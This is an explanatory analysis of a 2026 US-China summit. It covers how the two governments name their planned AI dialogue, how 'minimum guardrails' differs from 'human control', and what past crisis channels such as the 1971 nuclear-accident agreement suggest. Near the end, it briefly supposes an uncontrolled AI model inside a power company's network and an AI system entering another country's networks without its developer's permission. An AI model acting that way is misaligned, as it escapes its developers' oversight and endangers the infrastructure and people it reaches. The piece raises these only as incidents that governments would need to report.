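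The American government's own material adds little. The White House's *ICYMI* (2026), a release promoting a Fox News interview that Trump gave in Shenzhen, lists "Super Intelligence" among the topics in its headline. Because the release is publicity for an interview, a Chinese official could not hold Washington to it as a record of the meeting.

For Trump, "minimum guardrails" was a considerable change from leaving super intelligence exactly where it is. The phrase also suits his politics because it suggests limits that let development continue, and he said the same day that he opposed strong regulation meant to suppress the technology.

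The word "guardrails" has a worse history in Beijing. Biden's officials often wanted guardrails for the whole relationship, and in March 2023 Qin Gang, then China's foreign minister, said this really meant that China should not respond when slandered or attacked. That connotation may be fading, since Cai used the idea of shared guardrails favorably in May. Still, Xi's "human control" and Trump's "minimum guardrails" are not equivalent, because the first describes a goal and the second a quantity of rules. A government could meet Trump's standard with one rule on biological weapons without doing anything to keep AI under human control.

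Whether the promised November exchange took place depends partly on translation. The English texts use the word "exchange", which IANS thought seemed to refer to the leaders' own meeting in Shenzhen. By that reading it took place, since both leaders say they raised the subject. But the Chinese text says the next *duihua* (对话), or dialogue, would take place in November, and Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) calls it the "next round". A few sentences about AI in an hour-long meeting that also covered tariffs, Taiwan and Iran would hardly count as a round of dialogue. As of November 17, the governments had not announced a separate date. It remains unclear whether officials held their own session that month, and Xinhua's account of the leaders' meeting doesn't mention one.

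### When different names help and when they don't

One reading of this record is that different names make agreement possible. Trump could tell Americans that China had accepted his word, Xi never had to use it, and the two governments still promised the same channel. If either had insisted on a single name, they might have spent the summit arguing about it.

The two countries have even used different words to end a crisis. In April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance plane, which landed on the island of Hainan. China held the 24 crew members for 11 days and demanded an apology. The American ambassador signed a letter that used the words "very sorry". Chinese state media translated this as *shenbiao qianyi* (深表歉意), which sounds closer to an apology, while American officials insisted that they had not apologized.

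That case is less encouraging for AI than it looks, because the plane was on the ground and little got worse while the diplomats searched for words. An uncontrolled AI model in a power company's network would leave them much less time. In 2023, Isaac Kardon of the Carnegie Endowment already thought that another collision like the one in 2001 would be nearly impossible to de-escalate.

On the other reading, the governments have only postponed their dispute until the first emergency. In February 2023 the United States shot down what it called a Chinese surveillance balloon, and China called it a civilian airship that had blown off course. The two countries had a channel for calls between their defense chiefs, but when the Pentagon asked for one that day, Beijing refused.

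One argument for the first reading is that channels often come before definitions. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963 but did not agree on a specific trigger until 1971, when they promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorized or unexplained incident involving a possible nuclear detonation. By that standard, two months without a threshold is not long. Kyle Chan, a fellow at Brookings, expects cooperation to begin with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, according to EconoTimes, though he warns that distrust could hinder it.

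Both readings are partly right. The different names "SI Dialogue" and "AI Dialogue" are harmless because both delegations know which talks are meant. But officials have to decide whether an event is an "incident" before they call their counterparts, and the two governments don't share a definition of that word. Their disagreement over the dialogue's name is therefore probably less dangerous than their apparent agreement on "incident".

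The 1971 agreement also suggests that the missing definition could be short. The Americans and Soviets named one kind of event that both feared and promised to report it even if nobody could yet explain it. They never settled what "incident" means in general. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. Agreeing on a single example, such as an AI system that has entered the other country's networks without its developer's permission, would make the channel more useful than another statement about guardrails would.
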